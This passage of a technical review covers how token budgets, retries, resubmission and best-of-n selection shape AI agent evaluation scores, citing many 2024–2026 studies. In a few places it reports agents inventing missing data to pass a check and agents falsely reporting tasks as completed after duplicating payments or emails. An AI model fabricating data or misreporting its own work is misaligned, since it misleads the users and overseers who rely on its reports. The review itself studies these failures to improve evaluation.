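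*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why average success rises smoothly with token budget. A model's success rate on a single task tends to stay low and then rise steeply over a fairly narrow range of budgets. That range differs between tasks, so the average looks smooth. This pattern also makes smaller evaluations useful for some purposes. Twenty runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive model generations apart, although the full evaluation used 107 tasks, with five runs of each and 50 million tokens per run. Short runs were much worse at predicting which new tasks a new model could solve.

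Irregular proposes cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a guide to choosing a cap. Suppose ten runs cost $1 each under a low cap and one succeeds, so the cost per success is $10. Under a medium cap, the runs cost $3 each and five succeed, for $6 per success. Under a high cap, they cost $6 each and six succeed, for $10 per success. AISI and Irregular both found that cost per success fell and then rose as the cap increased. A deployer with many interchangeable tasks would do well to choose the cap with the lowest cost per success, but one who needs a particular task done may choose a much higher cap.

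AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so the main expense is repeating many tasks many times.

The most extreme case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens. At AISI's standard cap of 2.5 million, all of them would have failed, and the test couldn't have distinguished models that could finish with more tokens from those that couldn't. With up to 100 million tokens, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network has no active defenders,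 so these results don't show how the agents would perform against a defended one.

Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) introduced the cyber range The Last Ones in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, with budgets of 10 to 100 million tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, quotes their conclusion that newer models progress faster per token early on and have deeper specialist skills, which show in whether a model levels off or keeps progressing. A plateau can have different causes. McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of their five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both plateaued on The Last Ones, probably because Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps.

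### When a larger budget doesn't help

The clearest counterexample is METR's scaffold comparison, where quadrupling the token budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. METR had plotted the agent's score against tokens used, counting unfinished runs as failures, and ran this extra test because the score hadn't clearly levelled off at the original cap of 8 million tokens.

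A score that is still rising when the agent reaches the token cap doesn't guarantee that a higher cap would raise it further. The agent could see how many tokens it had left, so it may have timed its work to fit. METR notes that an agent short of tokens might submit many of its answers right at the end, which would make the curve climb there. In a later review, METR adds that one long run can stand in for separate runs at smaller budgets only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to come. When the stakes justify another run, an evaluator should raise the cap and repeat the test.

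An agent that isn't told its budget may leave much of it unused. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) raised the tool-call limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a ReAct scaffold from 30 to 100. The agent averaged 13.8 searches with the lower limit and 14.2 with the higher one, and its accuracy hardly changed, because it stopped as soon as it found a plausible answer. The result therefore doesn't show that further searching would have been useless.

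Longer runs can also lower performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four fields with progressively longer interactions. Most improved at first and then stalled or got worse, and some fluctuated or declined from the start. Agents failed tasks at long budgets that they had solved at short ones, because the growing interaction history interfered with their earlier reasoning. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), two of three search agents got worse with a large tool-call budget. The third, trained with the paper's own method, held steady, so training can evidently reduce the problem.

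AISI's curves keep the best score an agent reached at any point, so they can't show this kind of harm. An agent that finds the right answer and later replaces it with a wrong one still gets credit. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then spoiled it, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro. The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they appear to. AISI's curves are the better guide for a deployer who can recognise a correct answer when it appears, but a user who takes the agent's last answer may be worse off with a longer run.

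Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, which shows that high token use alone is no sign of productive work. The comparison doesn't show that a higher cap lowers accuracy, because the expensive runs weren't assigned larger budgets and getting stuck itself makes a run expensive.

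Extra tokens eventually bring smaller gains, even when agents keep improving. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where a solution can always get better. If an agent quit early, they resumed its session. All four kept finding better solutions, but more and more slowly, until continuing a session brought smaller gains than starting a new one would have. Better solutions were still possible. In one programming contest, the top ten human entrants kept improving for days and overtook both agents in the comparison.

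### Budgets and obstacle recovery

AISI's seven benchmarks include no deliberately placed obstacles. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, the agent has no working tools that could fail. On TerminalBench and the cyber tasks, commands often fail during ordinary work, so agents presumably used some of the extra tokens to recover, but AISI didn't measure how many. It does observe that gains seem strongest where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, cyber and mathematics. *TIDE* (2026), which examines how agents adjust to feedback in five environments, argues however that extra computation alone doesn't make agents better at adapting.

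The effect probably depends on the obstacle. If the import agent has to find a second service, a higher cap gives it more time to search. If nobody has the May figures, a higher cap can't produce them, and an agent that doesn't recognise this will only use up more of its budget. Bai and colleagues found a hint of this in the 100 coding tasks that all eight models failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on these tasks than on the tasks that all eight solved, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. The failed tasks had solutions, so they don't directly test whether a model stops when it should, but the results suggest that some models give up on a hopeless search much later than others. When an obstacle can't be overcome, the evaluator should count runs that hit the cap separately from runs in which the agent stops and explains why.

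Gaia2 comes closer to testing budgets and adaptability together. *ARE* (2025) describes it as a benchmark in which time keeps passing and events change the simulated world while the agent works. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that GPT-5 with high reasoning effort led with 42.1 percent overall. On the tasks with added noise, it scored 35.4 percent, while most models scored below 20. GPT-5 did better when it reasoned more, but it also took longer. That comparison varies reasoning effort, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a cap. It does show a problem that a token limit misses: when the world keeps changing, an agent that thinks too long about one obstacle may be too late to deal with the next.

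## Retries and resubmissions within one run

A budget limits how long an agent may keep going, but separate rules determine whether it may try the same thing again. Evaluators often report these rules as a single number of "retries" or don't report them, although "retries" can refer to three different allowances.

Suppose the data service is overloaded and rejects the import agent's request for May. With an automatic retry, the scaffold waits and repeats the request. The model receives only the May figures, so the retry needs no judgement from it. With a model-chosen retry, the model reads the error and decides to ask again, so the retry depends on how well it interprets the fault. Resubmission comes at the end of the run, when the software lets the agent hand in another table after its first, and it depends on whether the model can improve on a finished answer.

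### Obstacles the model never sees

Suppose an agent needs twelve months of data and must request each month separately, and each request fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. Without automatic retries, only 1.4 percent of runs (0.7¹²) are free of errors. If the scaffold tries each request up to three times, all three attempts fail only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³), so the model never sees an error in 72 percent of runs (0.973¹²). An evaluator who planted these faults to test how the model responds to them would be testing that in only 28 percent of runs.

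Zhang and colleagues' scaffold retried automatically, which let a script with no language model score almost as high as two leading models. Other tests are open to the same problem. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 240 tasks, 70 of which contain temporary tool failures. In one, a request for a payment history returns an internal service error and advice to try again. A scaffold that repeats failed calls would get almost any model past that error. Some agents in this benchmark write their tool calls as a program, so they can also include a retry loop. In that case the model chooses to retry before it has seen any error. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that either kind of retry only uses up budget when the fault is permanent, such as a missing file.

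"Retries" in a methods section can also mean repeated requests to the model's provider after a connection fails. Many evaluators make these requests, which have no effect on the obstacle in the task. Others restart the whole task, sometimes without knowing it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes test software that reran a task up to five times after any error, with a new random seed each time, and kept the last run. A reader would have taken the result for a single attempt. The same software replaced the error from a failed tool with an empty result, so the agent had no error message to diagnose.

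Some scaffolds detect problems but leave the model to fix them. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that returns an invalid action to the model with the required format and asks for a corrected one. It also offers guidance when the agent seems stuck. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, removing the correction step for invalid actions lowered the average reward on a simulated shopping site from 0.468 to 0.297, and the share of checks passed on a set of simulated apps from 38.5 to 31.2 percent.

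Intervening too often harms the agent's performance. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help, the shopping reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the model earned with no help. They also describe a simpler monitor that warned the agent whenever a page stopped changing. The warning got one agent out of a search loop. In another task, the page stayed the same because the agent had just selected the right product options, and after the warning it left the page and lost them.

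In ordinary coding work, most recovery seems to come from the model. *Finding the Right Fit* examined ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task in different scaffolds. The model initiated 180 of the 192 responses to signs of failure. Often the scaffold helped mainly by passing those signs to the model. One scaffold put a time limit on commands, so when a command hung, the model received an error and could act on it. The other had no limit, so the model received no signal. Only 11 of the 192 responses were plain repetition, and 7 of those came from a single run.

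### Retrying and diagnosis in ToolBench-X

Repetition is far more common when the tools are faulty. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduce ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks with deliberately unreliable tools. They confirmed that every task was still solvable by running a known recovery path with the fault in place and checking that it led to the right answer. The faults fall into five types, which they call hazards. The last column shows the average accuracy of the twelve models they tested.

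| Hazard | What goes wrong | What gets past it | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | Work out the new format | 42 |
| Invocation error | The request reaches the tool altered or incomplete | Check the inputs and rebuild the request | 26 |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | Retry a few times or use another tool | 33 |
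| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected form | Extract and convert it | 58 |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools give incomplete or contradictory results | Check each source and reconcile them | 32 |

Repeating the same call is the standard remedy for only one of the five failures. Yet after the first failed tool response, agents called the same tool again in 44 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the model. Some of these second calls may have used corrected inputs instead of repeating the first call exactly.

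Whether a model tends to retry or switch tools is a weak predictor of its accuracy. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the most accurate model at 51.3 percent, and GPT-4o, at 35.9 percent, both retried often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash switched tools more often and scored in the middle. The number of tool calls was also a weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.33 across the twelve models.

Doubao and GPT-4o also tended to fail in different ways. Tian and colleagues classified 73 percent of GPT-4o's failures as runs in which it kept calling tools without recovering, and 58 percent of Doubao's as runs in which it stopped early or gave an invalid answer. The same retry rule would not have suited both models, because GPT-4o needed to repeat itself less and Doubao needed to persist longer.

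To find out what limited the agents, Tian and colleagues took 200 of the tasks and had five models retry the ones they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction, with no information about the fault, raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84.0 percent with the hint and 52.0 percent with the extra rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 77.5 and 53.5 percent.

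The faults had lowered the models' scores by roughly 35 to 50 points, and the hints recovered 60 to 80 percent of that loss. The models could therefore complete most of the failed tasks once they knew what was wrong. Tian and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the main bottleneck. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that most models could repair an expired login when told the cause.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much better a hint is than more computation. Ten rounds is a small budget, since each round allows one action and most tasks involve about four tools, and the first attempt had only ten rounds as well. An agent with hundreds of rounds might find the fault by experimenting, as a programmer does. The extra rounds were also closer to a second run than an extension of the first. The agent started again with a record of its failed attempt, from which Tian and colleagues had removed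 anything that revealed the answer. Since the benchmark fixes its faults in advance, the agent presumably faced the same ones again.

The hints may also have done more than identify the fault. The standard instructions allow at most one retry per failed tool "without recovery hints", so a hint lifts that limit. They also mention input fields and format changes that a hint may require, which suggests that some hints included part of the repair.

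Both conditions depend on information a deployer may not have. The models got a second chance only after a failure, so somebody had to know that the first answer was wrong. A company that runs its own tools can often write the hint, because its logs record why a call failed. A deployer without access to such logs, or any way to spot a wrong answer, will get results closer to the models' original scores.

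### What resubmission adds

On general benchmarks, resubmission can raise scores more than a much larger token budget does. In the AISI study of seven benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers per run on five of them. After each submission, the software prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. In half of the runs, the agent also received oracle feedback, which showed whether the evaluator had marked the answer correct. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback showed the number of points earned. A run ended early if the agent submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

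The table shows the gain from the first answer to the best one in the run, in percentage points, averaged over six models.

| Benchmark | All runs | No feedback | Oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, although the agent was told only that its answer was "incorrect." Without feedback, 98 percent of runs on that benchmark ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. Feedback rules that answer out and gives the agent a reason to look for another. Agents that succeeded with feedback needed slightly more submissions than those that succeeded without it, so feedback seems to have kept them searching rather than led them to the answer faster.

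Feedback also made eventual success significantly more likely on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks. It may still reduce the number of submissions needed on TerminalBench, where agents reached 90 percent of their total gain by the fifth submission with feedback but needed up to 14 without it. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough to reach 90 percent with or without feedback.

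Newer models tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they got more tasks right the first time. This pattern is tentative because it comes from only six models. These benchmarks don't deliberately introduce tool failures, so the gains after a tool failure may be larger or smaller.

### Crediting the best answer or the last

If an agent submits answers with scores *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ, an evaluator can credit the best one, max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ), or the last one, *s*ₙ. If the import agent submits three tables and only the second is right, it passes under best-submission scoring but fails under last-submission scoring. The user receives the third table, which has the wrong figures for May.

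Best-submission scoring also rewards guessing. If each new answer has an independent 10 percent chance of being right, an agent that submits twelve has a 72 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of getting at least one right. Its last answer has only a 10 percent chance. An agent can guarantee a pass on a five-option multiple-choice question by submitting every option. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

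On pass/fail tasks with oracle feedback, scoring an agent's best submission gives the same result as scoring its last, because the run stops at the first correct answer. Without feedback, the choice of scoring rule matters. The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam came without feedback to the agent, but the evaluator used the answer key to find the best submission. A user without the key might get little of that gain.

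A user who takes the agent's last answer loses less when the agent sticks to good answers. Agents often made good answers worse on HealthBench but usually kept them on SWE-Bench Pro, so taking the last answer on SWE-Bench Pro preserves the 12.7-point gain from resubmitting without feedback.

### When a deployer has the same signal

Oracle feedback makes a test unrealistic when nobody could give that feedback in practice. For example, anyone who could mark answers to Humanity's Last Exam would not need to ask the questions. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof. A programming agent can run its program as often as needed to see whether it works. An attacker also usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is more realistic on AISI's cyber tasks than on exam questions.

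Many real checks are weaker than an oracle. A program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong result. A deployer who has only a crash test therefore can't expect an agent to match the score it gets when an evaluator runs a full set of hidden tests after each submission.

A weak check can even encourage the wrong behaviour. The import agent's employer could automatically reject any table with fewer than twelve months, which would tell the agent at once that May is missing, but a table with an invented figure for May would pass. In the tests by Woo and colleagues, some agents made up data when a service refused every request, and repeated messages that the table is incomplete might make this more likely. If the data don't exist, the check must accept a report that correctly says so, or it will discourage the right answer.

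Readers often can't tell which rule an evaluator used. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not disclose how many submissions a run allowed. Every source that disclosed the limit allowed only one.

### Retries with side effects

A retry is harmless when the agent is only requesting data, such as the figures for May, but it can do harm when the agent is paying an invoice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a payment that goes through but whose confirmation is lost, so the agent assumes the payment failed and pays again.

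In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action when they retry a request, using 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The agents sent emails, charged customers and launched software, and Li made selected requests fail in different ways. In most episodes, the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, and the agent could check whether the action had happened, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5 percent of episodes. Weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent.

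Checking fails when the first request is still on its way. The agent gets a timeout, looks for the payment, finds nothing and pays again, and then the first payment arrives. The same strong models duplicated the action in 56 percent of these episodes. Li proves that checking cannot fully solve this problem, because a lost request and a delayed one look identical until the delayed one arrives. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must at some point resend it, so it will also resend a request that is merely late. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

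The remedy is to make tools accept idempotency keys, which are labels that the agent attaches to its requests. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, however often it arrives. When Li made every tool accept these keys, agents used them in 98 percent of episodes, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. These rates come from tests with planted faults, so real services will produce fewer duplicates.

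When the software automatically retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent. Automatic retries can therefore lower the score when an agent acts on the world, although they raise it when the agent is only fetching data. Three commercial scaffolds running the same model otherwise behaved almost identically, so the retry rule mattered much more than the choice of product.

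Many tests would miss this damage. Li notes that earlier benchmarks of tool failure, including ToolMaze, score whether the agent completed the task but don't track whether a request that seemed to fail had taken effect, so a duplicate doesn't lower the agent's score. The agents' own reports aren't a reliable check either, since in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

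Counting duplicates alone isn't enough, because an agent that never retries would get a perfect score. *RetryBench* (2026) instead records the agent's decision after a timeout and replays it in every situation consistent with what the agent could see. These include situations where the request failed, is still pending, or has already succeeded. A retry counts as justified if it is safe in all of them, and as lucky if it works only when the request failed.

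Agents often cannot undo a mistaken retry. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public evidence on 50 agent scaffolds and related systems. Only 19 of 128 reports from real use described a full recovery, and none of the scaffolds had been shown to reverse the side effects of an action. People are more likely to write about failures than about smooth recoveries, so the true recovery rate is probably higher.

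Retries are also a problem when the number of tries is limited, as with the queries that Claude Opus 4.5 wasted in METR's tests. Some accounts lock after a few wrong passwords, and a company can't take back a report it has sent to a customer. For tasks like these, a score based on unlimited resubmission is too high, unless the deployer can let the agent practise on a copy of the system where mistakes don't count.

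## Independent attempts and best-of-n selection

An agent that has locked an account or paid an invoice twice can't repair the damage by trying again in the same run. In a test, the evaluator can restore the environment and let the agent restart the task with no memory of the first run. Such independent attempts can raise a score substantially, but a deployer benefits only if it can also start over and tell a good run from a bad one.

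### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Besides pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, evaluators use pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. An evaluator who has run a task *n* times and seen *c* successes can estimate both for any *k* up to *n*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero when *b* is larger than *a*.

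Suppose the import agent runs ten times and succeeds three times. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or about 0.92. Of the 45 ways to pick two runs, 3 contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3 ÷ 45, or about 0.07.

Plugging the observed 30 percent into 1 − (1 − *p*)^k instead gives 0.83 for pass@5, but this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. Three successes in ten is only an estimate of the agent's true rate, and because the formula is curved, overestimates and underestimates of that rate don't cancel. McFadyen and colleagues credit the unbiased formula for pass@k to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code. Pass^k appeared in 2024 in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that separates correctness from consistency.

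Two agents can have the same pass@3 but very different pass^3. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of 161 workflow tasks, such as scheduling and coordinating several online services. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a pass@3 of 80.8 percent, but Claude's pass^3 was 70.8 percent and Gemini's was 55.9 percent. A deployer who runs every task three times and can recognise a good result would find the two about equally useful, but the difference would matter to a company whose agent works unattended.

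### Why an average can't be extrapolated

An evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because the overall success rate doesn't determine how much additional attempts will help. In all three invented cases below, the agent succeeds on 30 percent of first attempts.

| How success is spread over the tasks | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
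| Every task has a 30% chance | 30% | 97% | Almost 0% |
| Half the tasks have a 60% chance, the rest none | 30% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Three tenths always succeed, the rest never | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how this spread shapes the curve for a whole benchmark. On any single task, each further attempt multiplies the remaining chance of failure by the same factor, 1 − *p*, so failure disappears exponentially. Yet earlier researchers had found a much slower improvement in the average over many mathematics problems:

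−log(average pass@k) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

When the average is close to 100 percent, the left side is nearly the share of tasks still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed on 128 of these problems that each one follows the exponential rule. The average improves slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these make up most of the unsolved share once the others are solved. They also prove that the average follows this slow curve if the number of tasks with success chance *p* varies as *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

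If single-attempt success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across tasks, the average success rate is 50 percent and the average pass@k is *k* ÷ (*k* + 1), so ten attempts solve 91 percent of tasks. If every task instead had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would solve 99.9 percent.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting the gain from many attempts by estimating how the chance of success is distributed across tasks, then calculating the curve from that distribution. On artificial data with a known answer, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from extending the observed curve. The method still requires an assumption about the hardest tasks, because a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success will usually show no successes in ten runs, just as an impossible task would.

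Agent tasks show the same uneven spread as the mathematics problems, which needed only a single answer each. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 ten times on each of 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld, and its success rate averaged 62.6 percent. Their results imply that the agent solved about 35 percent of the tasks every time, 44 percent sometimes and 21 percent never, so pass@10 was about 79 percent. If the agent had had a 62.6 percent chance of solving every task, ten attempts would have solved practically all of them.

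### Obstacles that defeat every attempt

Repeated attempts help an agent get past an obstacle only if the attempts differ. If the import agent thinks of looking for a second service in 30 percent of runs, ten runs will almost certainly include at least one in which it does. If it never looks, perhaps because its instructions name only one service, all ten runs fail for the same reason. They also all fail if every path the model chooses requires a permission that nobody has granted.

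The obstacle itself may also differ between attempts. Suppose an agent always succeeds when its tools work and always fails when a certain fault occurs, and the test software plants that fault in half of all runs. If the software decides at random for each attempt whether to plant the fault, pass@5 is 97 percent even though the agent can't cope with the fault, because it needs only one run without it. If the software plants the fault in the same half of the tasks every time, pass@5 stays at 50 percent. An evaluator who wants pass@k to measure adaptability therefore has to keep the obstacle in place across attempts.

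Ye and colleagues tested how random faults affect the two measures. On the workflow tasks, each call to a simulated service failed with a set probability, independently of the other calls. The fault was a rate-limit error, a server error or a delay of 2 to 4 seconds. In tests of three models, raising the probability from 0 to 0.6 left pass@3 nearly flat but lowered pass^3 by up to 24 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most robust, but its pass^3 dropped from 70.8 to 56.5 percent, while its pass@3 fell by about 4 points.

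An evaluator who published only pass@3 would conclude that these faults hardly matter, but a user who relies on every run would see many more failures. Some of the fall in pass^3 comes from the scoring itself, because recovery from faults counts towards the score and runs without faults get full marks for recovery. The faults were also transient, so repeating a call often worked. A service that stayed unavailable in all three runs would probably lower pass@3 as well.

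### Choosing the right run

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. A deployer has to choose one attempt to use. In best-of-n selection, the deployer runs *n* attempts and chooses one with a selection rule. The rule may compare the attempts with each other, or it may be a verifier, which accepts or rejects each attempt on its own, as a set of software tests does.

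Let *p* be the chance that a run is correct, *t* the chance that the verifier accepts a correct run, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the deployer keeps starting new runs until the verifier accepts one, the chance that the accepted run is correct is

*pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* = 0.1, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, a hundred runs contain on average 10 correct runs and 90 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts an average of 9 from each group. An accepted run is therefore correct half the time. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so allowing more attempts makes the deployer more likely to get an accepted run, but doesn't make that run more likely to be correct.

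A verifier that never rejected a correct run would raise the figure only from 50 to 53 percent. Cutting false acceptances from 10 to 1 percent would raise it to 91 percent, and switching to a model that is right half the time would raise it to 90 percent.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this ceiling in practice in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled many solutions to short programming problems, accepted those that passed the ordinary tests, and then checked them against a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

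They also found that more attempts led to more false acceptances, even though each attempt is independent. The reason is again the spread of difficulty. If half the tasks are easy (*p* = 0.9), half are hard (*p* = 0.01), and the verifier is the same as before, one attempt per task gives the deployer a correct accepted answer for 41 percent of tasks and a wrong one for 5 percent. If the deployer keeps trying until every task has an accepted answer, 54 percent are correct and 46 percent are wrong. Most easy tasks get an accepted answer early, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where most of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

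When a wrong answer does harm, it can therefore be better to stop early, even if attempts are free. Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong answer as four times as bad as a right one is good, and found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. These were coding models from 2024 and earlier, working without an agent loop, so the numbers are weak evidence about current agents, but the formula applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong work.

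Repeated attempts can select for dishonesty. Suppose nobody has the May figures, and the import agent says so in 98 percent of runs and invents a number in the other 2 percent. A verifier that accepts only a full table rejects every honest run. If the deployer allows 100 attempts, there is an 87 percent chance that the agent invents a figure in at least one of them, and the verifier will accept that run.

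### Best-of-n for computer use

Few desktop tasks come with a ready-made verifier, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used language models to compare runs. One model compared the screen before and after each action and described what had changed. Another compared these descriptions across all the runs and picked the best run. On OSWorld, choosing among ten runs this way raised the success rate from 62.6 to 69.9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49.8 to 60.2 percent for the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

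The results depended heavily on how the selector worked. A judge that scored each of the ten GPT-5 Mini runs separately reached 50.4 percent, hardly better than a single run. Comparing the runs side by side from sampled screenshots gave 56.0 percent, and the descriptions of changes added another 4.2 points.

Even the better selector missed much of the possible gain. The table shows results for four runs per task. Where a row lists several models, the four runs were split equally among them.

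| Models that produced the runs | Selected run correct, percent | Any run correct (pass@4), percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 | 68.4 | 80.5 |

Using all four models gave the highest pass@4, because different models solve different tasks. However, the selected run scored lower than it did with only the two models in the third row. Someone who ranked the mixtures by pass@4 would therefore put the four-model one first, even though a deployer relying on this selector would do better with the two-model one.

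Some of the gap comes from the benchmark. On the 159 tasks where GPT-5 had both successes and failures in ten runs, the selector chose a successful run 78.4 percent of the time according to OSWorld's checks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed by hand the choices that failed those checks and raised the figure to 92.8 percent, because the checks accept only one predefined solution. They apparently didn't look for errors among the choices that passed, so their review could only raise the figure.

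Of the 12 remaining mistakes, eight came from descriptions that got the screen wrong, for example by missing a minus sign. In the other four, the agent had changed a file with a program and then overwritten the change by hand. The selector tended to choose these runs because they contained more visible activity than runs in which the program had done everything in one step. For the same reason, it could also choose an agent that visibly struggles with an obstacle over one that avoids it with little visible activity.

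Judging ten runs to select the best cost about 3 cents per task, while a single run cost 72 cents and describing its changes cost 11 cents. Nearly all the cost of best-of-n in this setting therefore comes from the extra runs.

### One long run or several short ones

Comparing ten full runs with one is unfair if the ten use ten times as many tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used the runs from their study of inference budgets to make the comparison at equal total budgets. They measured how often one run succeeded with the whole budget, and how often at least one of ten runs succeeded with a tenth of the budget each. The first three numeric columns show results at the study's full budget, averaged over six models.

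| Benchmark | One run, percent | Ten runs, percent | Gain, points | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1 | 78.4 | 28.3 | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7 | 60.6 | 18.9 | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7 | 72.0 | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3 | 70.1 | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5 | 65.3 | 2.8 | 9–10 million |

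McFadyen and colleagues call the three benchmarks with small gains "stateful" because the agent works in an environment that keeps its changes during a run, such as edited files and computed results. The evaluator can still reset this environment between runs. On the other two benchmarks, the agent has no tools for working in such an environment and simply answers a question.

Splitting the budget hurts performance more in a stateful environment because every run starts from nothing. Ten agents on the same software task must each read the code, install dependencies and learn how the tests work. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens, a single run with 10 million could succeed, but ten runs with 1 million each would all fail. An exam question needs no such groundwork, so shortening each run does little harm, and a fresh start may lead to a different answer. This explanation fits the budgets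 in the last column, but the two groups also differ in subject and in how the evaluators grade answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stateful environment.

The HealthBench gain probably also includes some grading error. A language model grades the answers, and its scores often differed from those of two stronger judges by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and were too high about as often as too low. A task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes, so one error in the agent's favour can be enough, while an error against it often changes nothing. The errors therefore may not cancel out as McFadyen and colleagues argue they do in an average. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, which could inflate a ten-run result by at most about half a percentage point.

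On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The trend is tentative because it rests on only six models, and only 12 tasks on FrontierMath, but it suggests that a test with many short attempts will understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones.

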